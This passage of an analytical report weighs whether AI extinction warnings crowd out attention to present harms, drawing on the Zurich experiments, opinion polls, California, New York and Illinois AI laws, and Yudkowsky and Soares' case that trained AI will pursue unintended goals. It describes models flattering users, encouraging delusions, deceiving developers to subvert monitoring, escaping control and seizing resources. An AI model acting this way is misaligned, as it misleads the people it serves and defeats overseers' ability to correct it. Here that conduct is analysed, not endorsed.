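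The share sale is just as ambiguous. Buyers valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, ten weeks after a hundred million people had seen a post accusing it of gambling with their lives. The warnings evidently didn't scare buyers off, but that doesn't show the warnings attracted them, since buyers could also see the company's revenue. Anthropic's disclosure of risks to investors is poor evidence of either honesty or hype, because the law requires a company that plans to sell shares to disclose such risks.

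Better evidence would have to come from inside the companies, such as a record of managers choosing a warning for its effect on sales, or delaying a profitable model because they believed what they had said in public. Some may emerge from the new lawsuits against AI companies that Hiscott and Hendrycks also report, since courts can make a company hand over its emails.

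## The Zurich experiments: do extinction warnings reduce concern about present harms?

Extinction warnings might make readers care less about biased software or lost jobs, whatever an AI company hopes to gain by issuing them. This part of the distraction claim is the easiest to test, because researchers can show warnings to some people and not to others, then ask everyone the same questions. Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, did this in 2024. Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain.

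### How the experiments worked

Hoes and Gilardi recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and balanced each sample for gender and political ideology. Study 1, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. Study 2, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one study.

Each study had four groups. One read five headlines about existential threats from AI, each with a short opening text. Another read about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, and a third read about the benefits of AI. The control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi took real news stories and had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in tone between newspapers would not affect the answers.

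The researchers assigned people to the groups at random, which spreads existing differences, such as how much people already care about biased software, roughly evenly across the groups. If the extinction group then answers differently from the control group by more than chance would explain, the headlines are the likely cause. A survey finding that people who read a lot about extinction care little about biased software would be harder to interpret. The stories might have changed their minds, or people who never cared about bias might be more drawn to such stories.

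Participants answered up to three kinds of question about each type of outcome. The capability question was how likely AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi came to suspect that this question mixed two things, so in Study 2 they asked separately about likelihood (would it happen within ten years?) and impact (how significant would it be if it did?). Study 3 included all three kinds.

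A small experiment that finds no effect is only weak evidence that there is none. Suppose people's ratings on a ten-point scale typically fall about 2.5 points above or below the average. With 50 people in each group, luck alone can push the two groups' averages a point apart, so researchers could miss a warning that lowered concern by half a point. With 1,000 people in each group, luck rarely produces a gap of more than about 0.2 points, so researchers would probably detect the half-point drop.

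### Effects on concern about existential risk

The extinction headlines raised readers' ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by an average of 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3. A rise of 0.28 is the same average change as if 28 in every 100 readers had moved up one step.

Study 3 also included the capability question on a ten-point scale, but the result was less certain. Ratings rose by 0.31, with a P value of 0.04. A P value is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large by luck if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when it is below 0.05. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses before collecting their data. With that many tests, three or four would come out "significant" by luck even if the headlines had no effect. They therefore calculated adjusted P values, which account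 for the number of tests, and the adjusted value here was 0.25.

People still thought existential harm was less likely than present harms. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* quotes Gilardi as saying that respondents are "much more worried" about present risks. This goes a little beyond the data, because none of the three questions was about how worried people are, and participants in Study 3 rated the impact of the two kinds of risk about the same. Someone can think a house fire is unlikely and still worry enough to buy insurance. The similar impact ratings are odd, since one would expect the end of humanity to score well above biased decisions. Perhaps people give anything serious a high number, which leaves little room above it on a scale that stops at ten.

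### Effects on concern about present harms

If extinction headlines distract people from present harms, those who read them should rate these harms lower than the control group does. The table gives the difference between the two groups for each question. A positive number means the headline readers rated present harms higher.

| Question about present harms | Study | Scale | Difference | P value | Adjusted P value |
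|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | below 0.01 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven differences are positive, though only the first remains significant after adjustment. The negative one, from Study 2, is the project's best evidence for the distraction claim. People who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less if they happened, by 0.42 points out of ten, and the adjusted P value was just above the usual significance threshold.

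Study 3 was larger and did not replicate the fall seen in Study 2. Its P value implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.4 points for the effect on impact, so a fall as large as Study 2's looks unlikely. But chance would not often produce such a large gap between the two studies. Study 2 also differed in that half its participants were British and each participant rated one randomly chosen statement about present harms, whereas participants in Study 3 rated all of them. A simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 points. Together, the experiments make a large loss of concern very implausible, but they can't exclude a small one. Hoes and Gilardi say much the same in their text, where they report no "consistent evidence" of distraction, though their title is more definite.

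The result persuaded at least some people who follow the dispute closely. One critic, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, called the study a nice paper and admitted that he had been wrong about the distraction argument, though he had concluded this more than a year earlier.

### Editors, lawmakers and months of repetition

The experiments tested how one short exposure affected individual readers. Most of the critics in 2023 were at least as worried about the effect on newsrooms, legislatures and funders, where the mechanism would be different.

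If a warning about extinction replaces a story about wage theft, readers don't learn about the theft, even if their existing concern stays the same. The control group in Zurich read nothing, so comparing it with the extinction group can't measure this loss. Comparing people who read about extinction with people who read about present harms would come closer, but it would still leave out how editors choose which stories to run.

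The experiments also can't show whether warnings use up lawmakers' time or research money. Gilardi, Kasirzadeh and colleagues wrote in *We need to understand the effect of narratives about generative AI* (2024) that such narratives could influence research priorities and policy agendas. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, treats the Zurich result as evidence that warnings don't distract individuals, but leaves open how they affect funding and regulators' attention. It presents the result alongside an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential agendas for governing AI can leave out documented harms.

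The effect of repeated warnings is harder to judge. Five headlines are few compared with what the public read in September 2026, after Coxon left Anthropic, and longer exposure may well have more effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a talk and two-sided conversation at Harvard, after which the audience's median estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%. Without a control group, we can't be sure how much of the rise came from the arguments and how much from people sensing what the organisers hoped to hear. The audience had also chosen to come, and started out far more worried than most people. Still, a shift that large suggests that an evening of argument can have effects that a handful of headlines can't. To find out whether it also changes concern about present harms, researchers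 would need to send some people warnings every week for several months, and ask them about both existential risk and present harms.

### Do worries about AI reinforce one another?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long-running newsletter on AI, thought anyone should have expected the Zurich result. In his view, claims that one concern distracts from another are usually false. If someone explains a new way AI is frightening, you don't normally conclude that the other ways are less frightening, and you may well find them more so.

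He allowed for exceptions. Attention is sometimes limited, especially in politics. Also, when a person lists five dangers, opponents can attack the weakest and ignore the other four. So a warning about extinction could weaken the case against biased software, or the other way round, even if people have enough concern for both.

Worries about AI might reinforce one another. If you hear that a company can't control its most advanced system, you may reasonably wonder how carefully it tested the software that screens job applicants. The Zurich figures lean slightly this way. In Study 1, extinction headlines clearly raised ratings of AI's capability to cause present harms. In Study 3, the rise was smaller and was not statistically significant after adjustment. Because the control group read nothing, even the rise in Study 1 might be partly due to reading something alarming about AI, rather than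 to extinction warnings in particular. Mowshowitz's view that the results clearly showed an increase is too strong.

Psychologists have for years studied the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, which holds that people have a limited capacity for worry, so more worry about one threat leaves less for others. COVID-19 gave researchers a chance to test it, because a new threat arrived suddenly in countries where many people already worried about climate change. In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) tracked what people in the United States, Italy and China worried about and paid attention to, along with coverage in the news and on Twitter. As worry about COVID-19 rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. Worry about the two tended to go together, only partly because people thought the threats were connected.

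Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. They found little sign that the pandemic had reduced concern about climate change, which their participants still considered the bigger threat. Other researchers have found that climate worry fell during the pandemic and during wars. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of young people's mental health, calls the evidence for the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis mixed.

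Sisco and colleagues distinguish between worry and attention, and the distinction fits the AI dispute well. Mowshowitz seems mostly right about worry, at least in the modest sense that one worry about AI doesn't displace another. The critics' argument is stronger when it concerns attention, because a person can remain just as opposed to biased benefits software while never hearing about the latest case.

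The result also may not hold for campaigners. Most participants in the Zurich experiments had no stake in either side. Someone who has spent ten years working on algorithmic bias, or on preventing extinction, has colleagues, grants and a reputation tied to that problem, and may see the other as competing with it.

### What polls say about the two kinds of risk

Americans expected about as much harm from AI in their own lives after widespread news coverage of extinction warnings as they had before. Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that in March 2026, 55% told Quinnipiac University's pollsters that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from April 2025. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, a few weeks after Coxon's post, put the figure at 53%. It also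 found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The two-point drop in expected personal harm could easily be sampling error.

Concern about work has grown over a longer period. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 71% of Americans expected AI to mean fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in August 2024. Like Grunewald's figures, these don't show how much concern would have grown without the warnings, but they make it hard to argue that fear of extinction has replaced fear of unemployment. Gallup (2026) found that young adults in particular had become more sceptical about AI's effect on jobs.

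Comparing the two kinds of risk within a poll is difficult because the results depend so much on the wording. YouGov asked Americans about technology in general and found 41% concerned that it would end the human race, compared with 84% for its effect on misinformation and 83% for personal privacy. Quinnipiac asked about AI alone and found 73% concerned that it "could potentially threaten" human survival, which is much closer to YouGov's figures for misinformation and privacy. The events of September may explain some of the difference between the two extinction figures, but some is surely due to the questions, since it takes less to worry that AI could threaten survival than that a technology will end it.

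Quinnipiac also asked which concerned people more, and 52% said people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% said autonomous AI agents doing so. The first answer also covers catastrophic misuse, so the result doesn't show that people worry more about present harms than about takeover. Many people fear both human misuse and autonomous AI. Most Americans in a poll reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and about eight in ten of those in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) wanted AI kept under human control. Abroad, a Public First poll reported by GZERO Media found job losses, loss of human control and misuse among the most common fears, with no clear division between present and future harms.

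Fear of extinction may also take up less of people's attention than these percentages suggest. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters from May and June 2026. In that poll, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% of all voters put AI among their two most important issues. About a quarter of voters therefore considered extinction likely and still ranked other issues higher, so the belief can hardly have displaced many of their other concerns. The poll came before Coxon's post, and the September warnings may have changed these views.

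Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, found the same indifference to extinction warnings when they tested campaign messages on 1,063 people. They want the public to demand rules that would reduce catastrophic risk, yet existential risk was the least effective message in every demographic group, while jobs and children were the most effective. They also found that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the pause letter and the extinction statement, then rose in August 2025 with news stories about suicides linked to chatbots. Several of them work for organisations that run such campaigns, so they have an interest in which message succeeds, but a group worried about extinction has little reason to invent evidence that warning of it works poorly. If they are right, a present harm led people to look up rules for AI after two years in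 which extinction warnings had not.

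## California's SB 1047 and later laws: does planning for catastrophe crowd out other rules?

A legislature is a good place to look for crowding out because it has limited days in session and its members can oppose the same industry on only so many bills. In 2024, California's legislators considered SB 1047, a bill about AI catastrophes, alongside many bills about present harms.

### What SB 1047 would have required

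State Senator Scott Wiener wrote the catastrophe bill, SB 1047. CalMatters (2024) reported that the Senate passed it 32 to 1 in May and the Assembly passed it 48 to 15 in August. The bill covered AI models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and more than $100 million to train, as well as modified versions of them if the modifications cost more than $10 million.

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required a developer, before training a model covered by the bill, to protect it from theft and misuse, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety protocol explaining how it would test for dangers. The bill would have barred the developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a "critical harm". An outside auditor would have checked compliance every year from 2026, and the developer would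 have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's Attorney General. For a first violation that hurt someone or threatened public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or $20 million for a model that took $200 million of computing.

SB 1047 defined critical harm to include mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also included harm on that scale caused by a model acting with limited human oversight, if the same act by a person would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. This wording would let a court judge a model's conduct without deciding whether a model can intend anything.

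SB 1047 was less alarmist than its reputation. Its findings begin with medicine and wildfire prevention. The only finding about danger concerns technology that people might use to make weapons, and none mentions extinction. The literal warning about AI takeover appears mainly in the bill's definitions and duties. A reportable incident could be a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", if this demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm, and the required off switch is an obvious precaution against a system that resists correction.

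Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI, describe SB 1047 as framed in an "alarmist" narrative. They quote a statement of its purpose that refers to models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist", a phrase that isn't in the findings legislators passed. They also report critics' argument that such proposals steer American debate towards speculative threats and away from immediate problems. The bill's supporters could sound alarming. After the veto, Nathan Calvin, policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety's political arm, which co-sponsored the bill, warned in a California State Senate press release that catastrophic threats "may materialize quickly".

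SB 1047 was aimed at models nobody had built, but that is a weak objection to a safety rule, since fire codes also apply to buildings nobody has built. Critics who call the bill a distraction need evidence that it deprived Californians of some other protection.

### The veto, and what Newsom signed instead

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill picked out models by size and cost, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous.

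He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. The critics of 2023 had a similar view and wanted to regulate AI according to what companies do with it. On that approach, a small program that decides who gets a loan deserves more scrutiny than a huge one that writes poems.

Newsom pointed out that he had signed over a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" in the previous 30 days. The Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024) gives the total as 17 but lists 18:

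- Four deal with sexual images. AB 1831 and SB 1381 extend child pornography law to AI-generated material, SB 926 makes it a crime to distribute realistic explicit fakes that cause serious distress, and SB 981 makes social media platforms provide a way to report and remove them.
- Three deal with elections. AB 2355 requires disclosure of AI-generated content in political advertisements, AB 2655 makes large platforms remove or label deceptive election fakes, and AB 2839 lengthens the period before an election in which nobody may knowingly distribute them.
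- AB 1836 and AB 2602 protect performers, living and dead, from digital copies made without proper consent.
- AB 3030 makes health care providers tell patients when AI wrote a clinical message, and SB 1120 stops insurers from letting software replace a provider's judgement about treatment.
- AB 1008 applies privacy law to personal information inside AI systems, AB 2013 makes developers describe their training data, and SB 942 makes them provide tools for identifying AI-generated content.
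- AB 2876 and SB 1288 concern AI in schools, and AB 2885 gives the state a uniform definition of AI.
- SB 896 covers the state's own use of AI. It also orders an analysis of AI threats to critical infrastructure, including threats that could lead to mass casualties.

The signed bills are reasonable evidence against the distraction claim, as Swoboda and colleagues argued, since a legislature preoccupied with catastrophe would probably not have passed so many laws about deepfakes. The veto of SB 1047, which they also cited, is much weaker evidence because legislators had already spent months on the bill when Newsom rejected it.

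### The discrimination bill that failed

Any evidence that planning for catastrophe crowded out other rules has to come from the bills that failed, because the laws that passed can't show whether others would have passed too. AB 2930 is the obvious failed bill to check.

AB 2930 dealt with algorithmic discrimination, perhaps the harm that critics of extinction warnings mention most often. According to Fisher Phillips' *Landmark AI Discrimination Bill Stalls Out in California Legislature* (2024), the bill would have required businesses to tell workers and applicants before using AI to make important decisions about hiring, firing, pay or promotion. It would also have required businesses and AI developers to assess these systems' effects every year and send the results to the government. None of the 18 bills on Newsom's list does anything comparable.

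Lawmakers could not agree on a final version of the AI anti-discrimination bill. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Anti-Discrimination Job Bill Dropped by California Lawmakers* (2024), the bill went to the inactive file about 15 minutes before the session ended, three days after the Assembly passed SB 1047.

SB 1047 could have displaced AB 2930 by taking up hours that negotiators needed for it. Or it could have used up goodwill, if members who had just defied the technology industry over one bill were unwilling to do so again in the same week. According to MultiState's *The RAISE Act* (2025), a newsletter that tracks state bills, SB 1047 received most of the attention paid to state AI policy in late 2024.

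But AB 2930 was well known. IAPP's *A view from DC*, published by an association of privacy professionals, called it and SB 1047 the most famous of California's AI bills. Legislators had drastically narrowed AB 2930 on 15 August, which suggests that they were struggling with opposition to it and hadn't forgotten it. A similar bill also failed in Connecticut, where legislators weren't voting on SB 1047.

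In 2025, for the second year in a row, the legislature passed a bill about catastrophe, which this time became law, and failed to pass one about discrimination. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 2930, had introduced a successor, AB 1018, but held it back that September. Bloomberg Law's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Derailed by Tech Industry* (2025) reports that the industry's concerns helped to stop it.

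A critic can fairly cite this pattern, but it has another likely explanation. SB 1047 would have applied to the few companies that could afford to train enormous models. A discrimination law applies to every employer that screens applicants with software, so it gives far more businesses a reason to object. If that is why the discrimination bills failed, they would have failed without any talk of extinction.

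Comparing states with similar industries would help to separate these explanations. Suppose 20 states consider both a catastrophe bill and a discrimination bill, and 3 of them pass the discrimination bill, while another 20 consider only a discrimination bill and 8 pass it. That difference could reflect crowding out, but the first 20 states may also have more AI companies, which attract catastrophe bills and employ lobbyists who fight discrimination bills. Researchers could instead look for more direct evidence within one legislature, such as a committee that cancelled a hearing on hiring software to make time for SB 1047, or a sponsor who traded one bill for the other.

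The national figures rule out the strongest version of the claim, that planning for catastrophe leaves no room for other AI rules. In early 2025, MultiState was tracking 781 AI bills in 47 states, and it had just spent several weeks on discrimination proposals before it turned to New York's catastrophe bill. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* describes that bill as unusual because most state AI laws and proposals deal with issues like bias and discrimination.

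### From forbidding releases to requiring disclosure

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed Wiener's next attempt, SB 53. New York and Illinois followed with their own laws. All three laws define catastrophic risk in almost the same words, and more narrowly than the rest of this report does. The definition covers the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

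That last phrase is closer to takeover than anything in SB 1047's list of critical harms. The laws also define a critical safety incident to include a model using "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Critics of desire language would rather reserve talk of deception for people. The legislators used it for behavior an investigator could look for in a model's records, and did not say whether the model wants anything.

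While the definition moved closer to the literal risk argument, the duties became lighter, as the table shows.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53, California (2025) | RAISE Act, New York (amended 2026) | SB 315, Illinois (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No | No |
| Duty to be able to shut a model down | Yes | No | No | No |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 |
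| Deadline for reporting most serious incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | Yes, from 2026 | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must follow the framework and must not make misleading statements about it. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the law sets no particular standards for these disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage such risks. A company with a weak plan can therefore comply by publishing and following it, though outsiders can then see that the plan is weak.

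New York's law lost its strongest provision after the governor signed it. The December 2025 version prohibited deployments that posed a risk of critical harm, according to AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025). An amendment signed in March 2026 replaced that ban with rules close to California's, and New York's new rules take effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, does create an office in the Department of Financial Services, which large developers must pay for. It also sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

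Illinois restored the yearly audit when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls this a significant step beyond the other two states. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. But the auditor checks whether the company followed the law's framework and disclosure rules, not whether its models are safe.

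The explanations of the danger also got shorter. SB 53's findings name hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. New York's legislators kept the sentence about catastrophic risks but cut the examples, and Illinois's law has no findings at all. Newsom's public language changed too. The Office of the Governor of California's veto announcement referred repeatedly to catastrophic risks, but its *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) uses neither "catastrophe" nor "catastrophic" and presents the law as a way to build public trust while encouraging innovation. In Illinois, Representative Daniel Didech compared AI to cars, electricity and air travel, the Daily Herald reported. Legislators can evidently include takeover in a law's definitions and still promote the law without alarming language.

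OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois law. They may not have minded the rules much, since most large developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily. This explanation seems more plausible than the regulatory capture that David Sacks alleges, because the heaviest duties fall only on companies above the revenue threshold, which makes these laws a poor way to keep out small rivals.

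None of this does much for people suffering present harms. A hiring program that unfairly rejected a million applicants would not count as a catastrophic risk under any of the three laws, because it would kill nobody and destroy no property. Voters who hear that their state has passed an AI safety law may assume it covers such programs and stop asking for one that does. Newsom's worry about a false sense of security could apply here too, and a catastrophe law might displace other rules in this way even if it took up very little of the legislature's time.

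Two weeks after signing SB 53 in 2025, Newsom also signed a group of bills on present harms. The Office of the Governor of California (2025) lists measures on cyberbullying and sexual images, and one that prevents people who develop, alter or use AI from escaping liability by claiming that the AI "acted autonomously". The last measure directly addresses Doctorow's accountability sink. It is also compatible with SB 53, because a developer can still be to blame for letting a model slip out of its control.

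### Postponed duties in Europe and an inquiry in Washington

The European Union weakened some of its protections against present harms in 2026, apparently for reasons that had little to do with extinction. Its AI Act imposes duties on systems it calls high-risk, including software for hiring, lending and policing. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July, postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). When the European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it said that the technical standards companies needed were late and that many countries had not yet chosen authorities to enforce the rules. It also wanted to reduce the burden on business.

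The same amendment banned "nudification" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people, starting on 2 December 2026. So Europe acted quickly against one present harm while postponing action on others. California had similarly passed narrow bills on sexual deepfakes and dropped a broad one on discrimination. In both places, the laws that stalled would have imposed continuing duties on many businesses. Their breadth seems to explain the outcome better than whether the harm was present or future.

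The official reasons for the late standards are not conclusive, since a commissioner is unlikely to announce that the experts were busy working on catastrophic risks. To check whether they were, we would need to know how the Commission and the standards bodies divided their staff between high-risk systems and the most powerful general-purpose models.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is using old consumer-protection powers to examine the companies that issue the warnings. It confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, and reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, Axios reported.

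The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without a theory of superintelligence. If a company advertises safeguards it doesn't have, it may have deceived customers, whether the missing safeguard would have stopped a privacy leak or a model escaping its developer's control. The inquiry, like California's lawsuit against OpenAI, may also bring out internal documents that help test the marketing claim. But the FTC has a limited number of investigators, and those reading Anthropic's files are not pursuing companies that sell biased hiring software. The agency's staffing records would show whether it took those investigators off such cases.

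## "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies": the literal claim that AI will want things

The new state laws cover an AI model that evades its developer's control, but don't address whether such a model would want anything. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who is president of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think it will want things. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) makes the best-known case for taking talk of takeover literally, and much of that case depends on the third chapter, "Learning to Want".

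### What Yudkowsky and Soares mean by "want"

*Resources for Chapter 3*, a page in the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defines wanting by behaviour. By this definition, an AI that wants things will "reliably steer the world toward certain sorts of outcomes", anticipating obstacles and adapting when circumstances change. It may or may not also have something like human desires.

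In *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, Soares had earlier explained the idea using the example of a blender. Nobody says a blender wants to blend apples. But if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might start to talk as though it had goals, without claiming to know what was going on inside it. This is close to Dennett's intentional stance, but puts more emphasis on how many obstacles the machine can get past.

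Wanting in this sense comes in degrees, as Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate in *The Road to Wanting*, another companion page. A rock rolling downhill doesn't qualify, because it stops in the first ravine. A thermostat barely qualifies, because it keeps a house between 70°F and 74°F in most weather. But if its thermometer sticks at 67°F, it will run the heater forever, because it can't detect that the heating isn't working.

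The entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre watched a digger wasp leave a cricket outside while she inspected her burrow. When he moved the cricket a few inches, she dragged it back to the entrance and inspected the burrow again. She did this forty times. In another colony of the same species, a wasp seemed to catch on after two or three repetitions and took the cricket straight in. Yudkowsky and Soares see more purpose in the second wasp because she gave up a method that had failed and found another.

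They argue that training pushes AI systems in the same direction. A driver who has memorised "sharp left at the gas station" can make one trip, while a driver who knows the street map can plan any trip and get round a closed road. Developers who reward an AI for reaching its destination in many different cities will tend to get one that knows the map. Soares described this process for current models in Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025). A model writes out a long chain of reasoning about a problem, and if the chain leads to the correct answer, training reinforces whatever produced it.

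An invented example shows why this favours persistence. Suppose each attempt at a hard problem has a 30% chance of working, regardless of earlier attempts. A model that stops after one attempt solves 30% of these problems, and a model that makes up to three attempts solves about 66%, so training rewards the persistent model more than twice as often. Persistence would add only 5 points if each attempt had a 95% chance of working, so training selects for it more strongly when the problems are harder.

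In *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if developers tried to train this out again, the resulting passivity would make AIs less useful. AI companies have already retrained seemingly lazy models to push harder, and a model will need a lot of initiative to develop a medical cure.

This is a good argument that training produces persistence within a task, but a weaker one that it produces a goal that outlasts the task. An AI that assists a mathematician might try forty ways to prove a theorem and have no tendency to do anything once the proof is finished.

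### Why the goals might not be the intended ones

Persistence would be welcome in an AI that pursued what its makers intended. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI would do so, because many motives produce the same behaviour during training. In *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was trained to …*, they imagine an AI trained to paint a barn red. It might end up preferring bright colours, smooth arm movements, or approving looks from the owner, and these motives would all look the same while it was painting the barn.

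Yudkowsky and Soares use flattery as their real-world example in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*. Companies train chatbots partly on users' approval, and the two point out that the resulting data fit the goal of helping people and the goal of getting people to say they feel helped equally well. Training tends to instil whichever is easier. They compare this to how evolution gave squirrels an urge to hide nuts. A squirrel could in principle store nuts as part of a plan to survive the winter and breed, but that would take a sophisticated brain. The urge was much easier to produce and works well enough, although more than 70% of the nuts squirrels hide go unrecovered.

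In the human example, our ancestors' liking for sweet and fatty things led them to eat fairly well until people invented foods like Oreos. Soares uses this to explain why he isn't reassured by chatbots that are helpful most of the time. An observer of early humans could have thought they cared about having descendants, or about other things that happened to produce descendants. Both theories predicted the same behaviour until people had contraception. In his view, a chatbot's ordinary helpfulness also doesn't show what drives it, and the odd cases are more informative. For example, when asked what to tell someone with symptoms of psychosis, chatbots answer that the person should get some sleep, but in real conversations some have encouraged the delusions.

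Soares is right that good behaviour in training is weak evidence. But he goes too far in treating the behaviour of today's chatbots as no evidence either way. People ask them for a vast range of things that no trainer foresaw. If the chatbots' motives were only loosely related to helping, one would expect those requests to expose the difference more often than they do.

The comparison with evolution also has a weak point. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that training a model for a task is less like natural selection than like selective breeding. (Gradient descent adjusts a model's internal numbers, a little at a time, to improve its score.) A breeder, unlike evolution, can look at each litter, notice a bad temper, and choose other parents. This gives some reason for hope, since breeders did turn wolves into dogs. However,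 no breeder has had to produce an animal smarter than the breeder, and such an animal might behave well only until the inspection was over.

An AI could end up with the wrong goals without misunderstanding anyone. In *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that a sufficiently capable AI would know exactly what its operators meant, but they worry that it wouldn't care. The story of King Midas is therefore misleading, because it suggests a machine that takes its orders too literally. Soares compares people to ants under a skyscraper. The last step in the argument is instrumental convergence: whatever the AI is pursuing, it can probably get more of it with more sunlight and more computers, and eventually that leaves no room for us.

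### Wanting without feeling

Soares told Clearer Thinking that many people think a machine must be conscious to be dangerous, which seems to him a bit confused. In *Effectiveness, Consciousness, and AI Welfare*, he and Yudkowsky guess that most AI systems smarter than people would have no feelings, though they are less confident of this than of extinction.

Yudkowsky and Soares think that doing mental work is separate from feeling oneself do it, just as sneezing is separate from feeling a sneeze. With the right wiring, a body without a brain could go through the muscle contractions of a sneeze, and nobody would feel it. They also cite AIXI, an ideal decision-maker defined by a single equation. AIXI considers every program that could have produced its observations so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No step of the calculation involves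 awareness. AIXI would need infinite computing power, so it shows only that planning doesn't require consciousness in principle, not that a real machine could plan well without it.

In 1989 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, called it ridiculous to think that a machine could beat him, arguing that intelligence included intuition and imagination. In the first game of their 1996 match, IBM's Deep Blue gave up a pawn for a long-term advantage, which Kasparov had thought no computer would do. He won that match but lost the rematch in 1997. Deep Blue found inspired-looking moves by searching through huge numbers of possible continuations. It behaved as though it wanted to win, even though it had no intuition and no passion for chess.

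Yudkowsky and Soares reject some warnings that would seem to help their cause. They don't expect AI systems to take revenge for years of unpaid work, because nobody has explained why a machine would have the emotions behind revenge. They also write that a conscious AI would deserve rights and good treatment but would probably be just as dangerous.

### Fortnow's objection

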